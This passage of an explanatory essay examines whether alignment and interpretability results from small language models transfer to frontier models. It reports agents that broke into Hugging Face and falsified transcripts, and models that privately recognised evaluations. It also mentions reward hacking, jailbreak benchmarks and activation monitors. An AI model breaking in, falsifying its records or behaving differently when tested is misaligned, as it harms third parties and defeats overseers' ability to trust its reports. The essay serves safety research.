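The August study, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, had better results. Chen, Wen and Kirchner used agents running Claude Opus 4.8 to look for ways to fix ten flaws, including deception, flattery and giving in to jailbreaks (prompts that disguise a harmful request). The models to be fixed had about 2 to 7 billion parameters, and each proposed method got about 30 minutes of training on one chip.

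On each benchmark, the team scored a method by how much of the gap it closed between the original model's result and a perfect one. They combined the scores from three to five benchmarks for each flaw using a geometric mean, which is zero if any benchmark shows no improvement. The best methods' combined scores ranged from 26% for flattery to 96% for reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored).

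The researchers then reran one leading method for each flaw on a model 1.8 to 4.7 times larger. All ten methods improved results on a benchmark that the agents had never seen. In four cases the larger model also came from a different family. For example, a method developed on a Llama model with 3 billion parameters worked on a Phi model with 14 billion. These methods transferred across families better than most circuits have. The larger models also generally did better in audits where another AI model invents conversations meant to provoke the flaw.

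A training recipe carried over here, which is less demanding than carrying over a mechanism because nobody had to find the same attention heads in both models. The recipe could work on both models while changing different things inside them. About three quarters of all the methods the agents proposed also build training data from the model's own answers, so rerunning them on a new model produces data suited to it.

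Using several benchmarks probably helped too. When the agents optimised for a single benchmark for prompt injection (instructions hidden in the data a model reads), the winning method closed 70.9% of the gap on that benchmark. On three others, it closed 69.4% of the gap, closed 2.0%, and widened it by 11.9%. Three teams that each optimised for a single jailbreak benchmark all improved their score on it, but their winning methods made almost no difference on average to scores on other benchmarks. The April agents had also optimised for one dataset, so their methods may have been too specialised even before anyone tried them on a larger model.

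The increase in size was modest, though. The largest model in this test had 14 billion parameters, and Kimi K3 has 200 times as many. The ten successes are good evidence that a recipe developed on a 3-billion-parameter model will work on a 14-billion-parameter one, but they don't contradict the failure on Sonnet 4.

### The fix for Claude Opus 4.8

The same report describes a fix for a frontier model, but the agents developed it on that model itself, so it doesn't test whether fixes developed on small models work on large ones. The researchers gave Claude Sonnet 5 an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet been through most of Anthropic's alignment training. Over about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 sets of training data on that model and kept the one that scored best in the audits. That set had only about 2,400 examples and closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the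 released Opus 4.8.

| Agents developed the fix on | Researchers tested it on | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen models of 0.5 and 4 billion parameters | Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.5 points, within the noise |
| Ten pairings of a flaw with a model of 2–7 billion | Models of 4–14 billion | Improvement in all ten cases |
| GLM-4-32B and Qwen2.5-72B, separately | The same two models | 22% and 39% of the gap closed |
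| An early Claude Opus 4.8 | The same model | 65% of the gap closed |

Only the first two rows involve extrapolation. In the Opus experiment, the weaker system was the researcher, so the experiment tests whether a less capable AI can improve a more capable one, not whether fixes carry over from smaller models. Chen and colleagues do not report trying the fixes from the 2–7 billion parameter models on Opus 4.8, which would have tested that directly.

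The experiment still weakens the case for relying on small models, at least for a developer that can do dozens of short training runs on its own frontier model. Outsiders can't do this with a closed model. The 65% figure may overstate how well the method works, because it comes from the best of more than 50 attempts, as measured by the same audit used to choose it. Anthropic also did not test whether the gains survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks.

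### Fitting a trend over several sizes

Developers who plan large training runs have a different way to use small models. Instead of assuming that a result from one size holds at another, they train models of several sizes and extend the trend. The usual trend, called a scaling law, is

L(p, d) = E + A/p^α + B/d^β

where L is the prediction loss, p is the number of parameters and d is the amount of training data. The constants A, B, α and β come from fitting the curve to the small models. E is the loss that would remain however large the model and its data became.

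These predictions can be very good. In *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research*, König, Pawelczyk and colleagues (2026) cite a developer that accurately predicted the performance of a 67-billion-parameter model from runs using a thousandth of the computation. But they stress that small models alone can't show whether a trend will continue. Someone has to train a larger model to find out, so the extrapolator's circle applies to trends too.

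*Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) argues that trends fitted to very small models had a poor reputation because the models were poorly tuned. Tuning means choosing the settings of a training run, or hyperparameters, such as the learning rate. The team fitted scaling laws to models of 4 to 34 million parameters and tested the laws on models of up to 268 million, about eight times the largest size in the fit. The results depended on how many combinations of settings the team tried at each size.

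| Combinations tried per size | Resulting scaling law |
|---|---|
| 4 | None visible |
| 16 | Still not reliable |
| 64 | Visible, but imprecise |
| 256 | Accurate |

Small models need more tuning because fewer settings work well for them. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of random combinations of settings came within 0.1 bits per character of the best achievable loss, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. With only four random tries, the points on the curve depend mostly on luck, because the chance of trying at least one such combination is about 28% at the smaller size and about 73% at the larger.

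Even a well-tuned scaling law becomes unreliable far from the data. Lourie and colleagues compared fits to separate samples of runs. The fits agreed near the sizes tested, but their estimates of E varied widely, and E dominates the prediction for a very large model.

Whether to fit a shared E or separate ones mattered when the team compared two versions of the transformer, one that rescales activations before each block (pre-norm) and one that rescales them afterwards (post-norm). Pre-norm did better at the sizes they tested. With a separate E for each version, the fitted curves implied that post-norm would eventually do better, but with a shared E pre-norm stayed ahead. The team chose pre-norm, partly because it was easier to tune. They already knew that the field had settled on pre-norm, so the case is a weaker test than a real prediction would have been.

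### When the best choice changes with size

Researchers often need to know only which of several options will work best in the large model. Small-model experiments then need predictive validity, as animal tests of drugs do. *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* (2025) measured it for different mixtures of training data. The rank correlation between small and large models was below 0.75 with standard learning rates, but rose above 0.92 when the small models were trained with much lower ones. By Scannell and Bosley's estimate, that is a large improvement for a change in one setting.

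Better measurements of a small model don't always help predict what will work in a larger one. *Selecting Repetition Counts Across Model Scales in Data-Constrained Pretraining* (2026) tested how many times to repeat a limited set of training text. With 35 million parameters, 36 repetitions gave a lower loss than 24, but with 80 million, 24 repetitions gave the lower loss, by 0.139 nats.

Suppose option b beats option a by m in the small model, and let δ be the change in an option's loss from the small model to the large one. The advantage of a over b in the large model is then

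δ(b) − δ(a) − m

The ranking reverses if this is positive. More small runs improve the estimate of m but not of δ, which also depends on the larger model.

A method can also appear to work less well on larger models because it was applied badly. In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, Wen, Hall and Ma (2025) tested newer optimisers, the procedures that adjust a model's weights during training. The best ones were 1.4 times as efficient as the standard optimiser at 100 million parameters but only 1.1 times at 1.2 billion. In *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales*, Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2025) adjusted the learning rate and another setting to the size of the model, and such optimisers stayed about 1.4 times as efficient as the standard one from 190 million to 1.4 billion parameters. With the wrong adjustment,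 the advantage quickly disappeared. The fix for Sonnet 4 may have failed for a similar reason, as its developers suspect.

### Gains that grow with scale

Some methods help large models more than small ones. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to account for an earlier estimate that better algorithms made language model training 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. In small models, the improvements they tested, together with published estimates for others, explained a factor of less than 100.

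They attribute most of the difference to two changes whose benefits grow with computation. The larger was the move to transformers from LSTMs, an older design that processes text one token at a time. Suppose that the part of the loss above E falls as C^−s for the old design and C^−t for the new one, where C is the computation used. If t is greater than s, the new design's efficiency advantage grows in proportion to

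C^(1 − s/t)

For example, if s is three quarters of t, the advantage grows tenfold for every 10,000-fold increase in computation. The team measured a 7.9-fold advantage at one level of loss and a 29-fold advantage at a lower one. Extrapolating the trend to 2023 levels of computation gave a 352-fold advantage.

The other change was in how developers divide computation between parameters and data. Under an influential 2020 scaling law, parameters should grow much faster than data. Developers followed it and trained large models on too little text, until a 2022 study found that parameters and data should grow at the same rate. Later researchers traced much of the error to choices that mainly affected the smallest models, such as how to count parameters. The 2020 law was based on models of several sizes, but it still misled developers about the large models they most wanted to improve.

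Gundlach and colleagues warn that a transformative idea may look modest or even harmful in a small model. If so, researchers who screen ideas on small models will discard some of the best. But their figure of 352 is a long extrapolation from models with fewer than 30 million parameters. They also concede that better tuning could change the LSTM's trend, and the results of Lourie and colleagues make that a serious concern. Both problems leave the size of the effect less certain than its direction.

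Reinforcement learning has similar reversals. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) reports that methods that look better with little computation can level off at lower performance. Fitting a curve to the early part of training can reveal this before the full run. *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025) extrapolates a trend from models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters to one with 72 billion, a much smaller increase than from Qwen to a frontier model.

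### Why a mechanism may not follow the trend

Prediction loss follows unusually regular trends as models grow, because it averages over so many predictions that sudden changes in a few skills barely affect it. Performance on particular tasks is much less regular. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) found that task performance closely followed a simple linear trend in only 39% of the cases examined.

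Researchers comparing two architectures can partly avoid this problem, because models trained on the same data tend to have similar abilities when they have the same loss. This no longer holds when the training data change, as they do with most alignment fixes. Researchers therefore can't predict much from a good scaling law for loss about whether a fix will still reduce deception in a larger model.

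Averages can also hide how individual models behave. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, 2025) trained small transformers on addition from hundreds of random starts and tested them on longer sums than those in their training data. At many sizes, the models split into a group that handled the longer sums and a group that did not. The share in the successful group rose gradually with model size.

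Suppose that each training run produces a model that scores 90% if the run succeeds and 10% if it fails. If 20%, 50% and 80% of runs succeed at three model sizes, the average scores are 26%, 50% and 74%. These averages lie on a straight line, although no model scores close to 50%. A developer usually trains a frontier model once, so they could use the trend to estimate the chance of success but not to predict whether that run will succeed.

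Zhao and colleagues saw a similar split in a real language model. They made 80 copies of Qwen2.5-0.5B, randomly reset part of each, and trained them further on text that included some multiple-choice questions. Some copies learned to answer in the right format, and others scored near zero. When the model had 1.5 billion parameters, all the copies learned the format.

To fit a trend to a mechanism, researchers must measure it as a number, such as the accuracy lost when they remove certain heads. This worked when Yin and Steinhardt tracked induction heads across 12 models. But researchers can't fit a trend to a mechanism that the small models lack, such as planning for "an", and the loss curve wouldn't show whether a larger model had switched to another method.

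Biologists estimated the colossal squid's metabolism from smaller squid, and common descent gave them a reason to expect it to follow the same trend. For prediction loss, developers have a record of successful forecasts and some instructive failures. Nobody has yet built a similar record for mechanisms.

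## Which tests would make the inference more reliable?

An AI laboratory can switch off attention heads in its own frontier model, whereas toxicologists may not test a suspected poison on people. The extrapolator's circle therefore mostly disappears for the laboratory once that model exists. If a circuit has been found in a small Pythia model, the laboratory's researchers can look for it in the frontier model. Outsiders usually have to study a substitute. Nobody can examine a model that hasn't been trained yet, although its developer has to choose the training and safeguards in advance. Once the model has been trained, somebody can check the predictions made about it.

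### Access in late 2026

Until recently, outside evaluators often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before its release, according to Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). Even investigators working on site could see little. In July 2026, AI agents in a cybersecurity test at OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, and the safety group Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) points out that they relied on about 1,300 transcripts and the agents' message board. METR found that the agents had falsified parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. METR could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI said its own researchers couldn't either. A laboratory that wants to examine a model after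 an incident has to keep it available.

Access widened that autumn, when Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced employee-like access for a METR team. The team had six members, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic can still require redactions, and those it required in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could publish its main conclusions and disclose whether they depended on the redacted evidence.

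OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on 16 November, announcing assessments by four outside groups. Apollo Research has six people at OpenAI for four months (*A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*, 2026), and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's own alignment tests. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and the interpretability company Goodfire will analyse model internals. Depending on the task, the groups can get model checkpoints, source code and training data. Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) but argues that they fall short of the employee-level access OpenAI's chief executive had promised. He thinks Goodfire's part looks much like contract work, since its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

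Evaluators embedded in AI companies could make small-model research much easier to check. Outside researchers could send them a prediction about a closed model. The evaluators could then run the intervention to test it and publish only whether the prediction held, which would reveal little that the company would want to redact.

Everyone else can work on open models, which now include very large ones such as Kimi K3. Some tools are public too. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) released an improved Jacobian lens in *Circuits Updates*, with a demonstration on a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model.

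Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that Anthropic's interpretability team has found it difficult to explain networks completely, even with full access to them, and has shifted towards safety research that could be useful within 6 to 18 months. One reason for the urgency is that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way. Anthropic already runs monitors that read activations, but the team does not consider them reliable enough to be a main safeguard.

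Some of these monitors build on tools that translate activations into text. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes one such tool. One copy of a model learns to describe an activation in words, and another learns to rebuild the activation from the description. During an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions revealed cases in which the model internally represented its situation as a test without mentioning this in its output. The training rewards accurate rebuilding rather than truthful descriptions, so the team checked these cases with other methods. They also tested the tool on a deliberately misaligned model. Even with complete access to its frontier model, the laboratory needed a model with a known flaw to find out how well the tool worked.

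### What stroke researchers changed

Stroke researchers have spent decades trying to reduce the number of treatments that work in animals but fail in patients. In 1999 the Stroke Therapy Academic Industry Roundtable (STAIR) published criteria for animal studies. It recommended blinding experiments, testing a range of doses and checking how late a treatment could start and still work. The stroke drug NXY-059 met more of the criteria than earlier drugs had, yet it failed in a trial of about 3,300 patients. A later review found that the drug had helped animals much less in the studies that used randomisation and blinding. In 2009 STAIR added randomisation to its criteria, along with tests in old and sick animals.

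The US National Institutes of Health then funded the Stroke Preclinical Assessment Network (SPAN), which ran an animal study much like a large human trial. Six laboratories followed one protocol, with random allocation and blinded scoring. They tested six treatments on 2,615 rodents, including some that were old, obese or had high blood pressure. Only uric acid passed the threshold for efficacy, and an earlier trial of it in about 400 patients had found no clear benefit. All six treatments had looked promising in earlier animal research, so SPAN's test was evidently stricter, but nobody knows yet whether it better predicts what helps patients. By the odds calculation for drug tests, a stricter test helps only if it rejects a larger share of the bad treatments than of the good ones.

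Another reform is to vary the laboratory animals, which are usually kept as alike as possible. McGill and Threadgill describe two groups that disabled the gene *Mapk9* in mice and gave them the painkiller paracetamol, which can damage the liver. One group concluded that the gene protects the liver, and the other that it makes the damage worse. A later study explained the contradiction by showing that the gene is protective in one substrain of the standard laboratory mouse and harmful in another, nearly identical substrain.

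McGill and Threadgill recommend repeating an important result in at least one other genetic background before a clinical trial, since each failed trial costs about $45 million. Researchers have made animal results more reproducible by splitting an experiment between several laboratories, or into smaller experiments run at different times. There is less evidence that such variety improves predictions about people, and much of it is retrospective. For instance, genetically varied mice showed the liver injury that a drug for low blood sodium causes in some patients, but researchers ran that test too late to inform the drug's trials.

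Interpretability researchers can copy most of this with few resources, for instance by retraining a small model from another random start. Blinding also matters, because deciding what an attention head does often takes judgement. Whoever decides whether a head counts as a name mover should not know what happened when a colleague removed it.

### A prediction that could fail

Suppose researchers study the 160-million-parameter Pythia model as it completes "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to". They find S-inhibition heads, which make the model less likely to predict the repeated name, and want to know whether such heads matter in a frontier model.

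Researchers first have to choose whether to test a claim about existence, presence, main cause or control. If they choose main cause, the claim might be that models correctly complete sentences with a repeated name largely because some attention heads make them less likely to predict that name. This is a functional claim on Trott's axes, so it doesn't specify which layer the heads are in.

Next, researchers write down what they expect to find in each new model before they test it. A good prediction would probably fail if the claim were false. "Larger Pythia models have heads that attend to repeated names" is a poor prediction because it would probably come true even if those heads had no effect on the answer. A good prediction also needs a number, such as how much the correct name's lead over the wrong one should shrink when researchers remove the heads.

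The choice of measure matters because, in Xu's experiments on OLMoE, a prediction about accuracy would have failed while one about the lead would have succeeded. Researchers should also remove a fixed share of the heads instead of a fixed number, because larger models tend to use more heads for the same role. They should choose the heads using one set of sentences and measure the effect of removing them on another. Otherwise, some heads will look important only because of chance features of the sentences used to pick them.

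Their written plan might look like this, with thresholds invented for the example:

| What changes | Models | Prediction when the heads are removed |
|---|---|---|
| Random start | Nine training runs of Pythia-160M | The lead falls by at least half in eight or more runs |
| Size | Pythia models of 410 million to 12 billion parameters | The lead falls by at least half at every size |
| Family | OLMo 1B and a Qwen model of similar size | The same |
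| Later training | The base and chat versions of one model | The same in both versions |

Where possible, the test in each row changes only one thing, so that a failure points to a cause, which the failure of Anthropic's fix on Claude Sonnet 4 did not do.

Even if all nine runs in the first row have the mechanism, the 95% upper limit on the share of runs without it is still about 28%, because if 28% of runs lacked it, nine runs in a row would all have it about 5% of the time. This uncertainty matters because developers usually train a frontier model only once.

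The difference in size also makes the inference less reliable. Kimi K3 has 17,500 times as many parameters as Pythia-160M, which is more than four tenfold increases. If a mechanism had an independent 90% chance of persisting through each tenfold increase, it would have about a 66% chance of persisting through four. Testing models of intermediate size replaces some of those guesses with results. Tigges and colleagues have already extracted this circuit from Pythia models of up to 2.8 billion parameters, so predictions about larger models would be the most informative.

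Later training needs its own row because studies differ on how much it changes a model's mechanisms. *Navigating by Old Maps* reports that fine-tuning considerably altered the circuits it examined. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, compared individual neurons in base and fine-tuned models and found that fine-tuning reuses functions learned in pretraining. Both findings can be right, since a neuron may go on responding to the same text while the model relies on it more or less for a given task. Shone and Dunlap also found that most of the methods they tested for making a model forget hazardous knowledge seem to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. A mechanism can therefore survive later training even when the behaviour disappears, and only an intervention or some other examination of the model's internals would show this.

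Architecture also deserves a separate test, though it is hard to vary on its own. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that a flawed architecture misled the whole field. Early interpretability researchers worked largely on InceptionV1, an image-recognition network, and could interpret almost none of the neurons in its last layer, which helped convince many of them that networks store concepts in superposition. Cammarata, who was one of them, reports that changing only the architecture, while keeping the size and training data the same, made 99–100% of those neurons easy to interpret. Cammarata calls this a working hypothesis, and people can find readable patterns even in networks with random weights. But if Cammarata is right, researchers mistook a flaw in one architecture for a property of neural networks in general.

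### Why ten Pythia models are not ten tests

The Pythia models share a design and training data, which makes them good for isolating the effect of size but poor evidence that a mechanism exists in other model families.

Suppose researchers think S-inhibition heads are equally likely to be a general solution or a quirk of Pythia's training. A second Pythia model might have a 95% chance of having the heads if they are general and a 90% chance if they are a quirk. Finding them there would raise the probability that they are general from 50% to only 51%. A model from another family might have a 90% chance of having them if they are general and a 20% chance if they are a quirk of Pythia. Finding them in that model instead would raise the probability from 50% to 82%.

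Statisticians express the same problem as an effective number of independent tests. If results from any two of n models have a correlation of ρ, that number is

n_eff = n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

If results from different models have a correlation (ρ) of 0.8, two models count as about 1.1 independent tests and ten count as about 1.2. Adding more models never raises the number above 1/ρ, or 1.25. Nobody has measured ρ for circuits, and it probably differs between mechanisms. But a paper that reports a circuit in six Pythia models, or six Qwen models, provides much less evidence about Claude than six independent tests would.

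Different model families are not fully independent, because most developers train on overlapping web text and use similar designs. If we found the same mechanism in a transformer and a network without attention heads, we would learn more about the task but less about which heads to look for.

### Testing the weakest stage in the largest model

Removing every head in turn from a very large model takes a lot of compute. Following comparative process tracing, researchers could use less by starting with the stage most likely to differ from the small model. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the small model's circuit detects the repeated name, sends information about it to the last token and uses that to decide which name to copy. A frontier model might do the middle step differently. It could work out that the answer is "Mary" while reading the sentence and carry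 that answer to the last token, without any signal to avoid "John".

The last token is a convenient place to check because the model computes its next word from the activations there, so the information has to reach that token whatever route it takes. Researchers could run the model on a second sentence, "When Anna and Mary went to the park, Mary gave a book to", whose answer is "Anna". They would save the last token's activations at one layer and substitute them for those in the original sentence. The model's answer would then show what the saved activations contained.

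| Answer after the replacement | What the saved activations probably carried |
|---|---|
| Mary | Nothing yet that decides between the names |
| John | A signal to avoid Mary, or to avoid the second name |
| Anna | The answer itself |

If the model works as the Pythia circuit does, repeating this at every layer should change the answer from "Mary" to "John" over some range of layers, and to "Anna" only in later ones. A model that never answers "John" probably uses a different mechanism.

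The experiment doesn't require identifying matching heads, so it would work even in Kimi K3, where it is unclear what would count as a match. Outsiders with enough hardware could run it on that model, and others could start with a smaller open model. An embedded evaluator could run it on a closed model. But the result would show only what information reaches the last token. To support the claim about the main cause, researchers would still have to remove the components that supply the signal and check whether another route supplies it instead.

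A good design also includes replacements that should not change the answer. In this experiment, researchers could replace the middle-layer activations with those from "When John and Anna went to the park, John gave a book to". Both this sentence and the original produce the same signal, whether it is to avoid John or to avoid the first name, so the answer should stay "Mary". If it changes, the replacement itself is disrupting the model.

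When researchers remove heads, they can also remove random heads from the same layers for comparison, as Xu did. They can test an unrelated skill, such as matching verbs to subjects, to see whether the heads matter for this task or for almost every task. They can also check the method by running it on an untrained network, since a method that finds an S-inhibition circuit in random weights would probably find one in any network.

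### Keeping a record of failures

If researchers mainly publish the small-model findings that carry over to larger models, nobody can work out how often such findings carry over. Drug researchers have met this problem with progesterone, which failed in human trials after many encouraging rodent studies. Interpretability researchers have published some failed transfers, such as Jacopin's on rhyme planning, but readers can't tell how many others remain unpublished.

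A public register would help if researchers entered the claim, the models and the predicted result before each experiment, then added the outcome, whatever it was. Even a small register would be informative. If 30 of 40 predictions came true, the 95% confidence interval for the success rate would run from about 60% to 86%. That rate would apply only to claims like those in the register, so we could learn little about deception from easy predictions about copying words. The register should also include some mechanisms that looked unimportant in small models. Otherwise it would have the same gap as the drug data, because drugs that fail in animals are rarely tested in people.

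### Scoring the overlap between sizes

Some researchers have proposed standard scores for transfer between sizes. One proposal, *D07 — Cross-Scale Transfer*, finds the circuit for a task separately in GPT-2 small, medium and large, which have 117, 345 and 774 million parameters by its count. It matches the components by their role and relative depth in the network, then calculates

overlap = |φ(C₁) ∩ C₂| / |C₂|

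One proposed test uses a rule to match the components of the smaller model's circuit to counterparts in the larger model, then measures what share of the larger model's circuit those counterparts cover. A share above 70% counts as evidence that the circuit does not depend on model size, one between 40% and 70% means that only the core carries over, and one below 30% suggests an artefact of the model's size. The proposal also includes checking whether the matched components reproduce the behaviour about equally well on the same prompts.

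Matching by role and adding a functional check are both sensible, but the overlap score can overstate or understate how much carries over. Suppose the small circuit has 20 heads, the large one has 50, and every small head has exactly one counterpart in the large circuit. The score is only 40%, even though the whole small circuit carried over. Circuits tend to grow with model size, and that growth alone may lower the score.

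A loose matching rule inflates the overlap score, because the formula does not penalise matched heads that play no part in the larger circuit. GPT-2 medium has 384 attention heads. If the rule assigns the small circuit's roles to 120 of them, those heads will cover about 31% of any circuit by chance, and a rule that picked all 384 would score 100%. Researchers could fix much of this by also reporting the share of matched heads that belong to the larger circuit, and by comparing the overlap with that of random sets of the same number of heads at the same depths. Gröger and colleagues made a similar comparison with chance for representations by shuffling captions.

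The score bands also need support from data. Circuits found on two sentence forms in the same model can overlap poorly, so a score below 30% between two models does not show that their difference in size caused the low overlap. The overlap between two training runs of the same size would be a better baseline. The proposal calls invariance to size the strongest form of generalisation, but the three GPT-2 models share a developer and training data, and the largest is less than seven times the size of the smallest. Agreement across them would not test whether the result holds in another model family or after a thousandfold increase in size.

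### Should researchers study only large models?

Many researchers would skip most of this and go straight to the most capable models whose internals they can access. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda explains why the Google DeepMind interpretability team has moved in that direction. The main example is Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model appeared to show no misalignment, but only because it had recognised that it was being tested. Anthropic's researchers computed the difference in activations between a prompt about being in a test and a prompt about talking to a real user. Subtracting this difference seemed to stop the model from treating the evaluation as a test, so they could measure its behaviour again.

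Nanda draws two lessons from this. The first is that nobody could have studied the behaviour in earlier models, which were not capable enough to show it. The second is that the attempt to fully reverse-engineer networks contributed nothing to the solution, which needed only a subtraction. The team now picks a concrete task that current models make possible, such as stopping a model from noticing a test, and judges a technique by whether it helps with that task. Nanda reports that, by this standard, sparse autoencoders were good at suggesting explanations nobody had thought of, although they did worse than simpler tools on known concepts.

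Studying the 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen model, however carefully, can't teach researchers about a planning mechanism that it lacks. This is a strong argument against perfecting an account of GPT-2 small in the hope that it will eventually make a frontier model safe.

Even when researchers can study large models directly, they still need small ones for experiments that nobody will run on Claude Fable 5.2. For example, they can retrain Pythia-160M nine times to see whether a mechanism is an accident of one training run, or change one feature of its data or design at a time. If the field worked only on large models, it would also depend on the few organisations that can run them, and most outsiders could not repeat the experiments.

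Studying frontier models directly also involves extrapolation. Nanda chooses tasks on today's models as stand-ins for what researchers will need to do with later, more powerful ones. The gap between Sonnet 4.5 and a model that does not exist yet is much smaller than the gap from GPT-2 small, but the later model may have several representations of being tested, or recognise tests from different clues. Anthropic's researchers can predict in writing whether the same subtraction will work on the later model, then run the experiment when it is ready.
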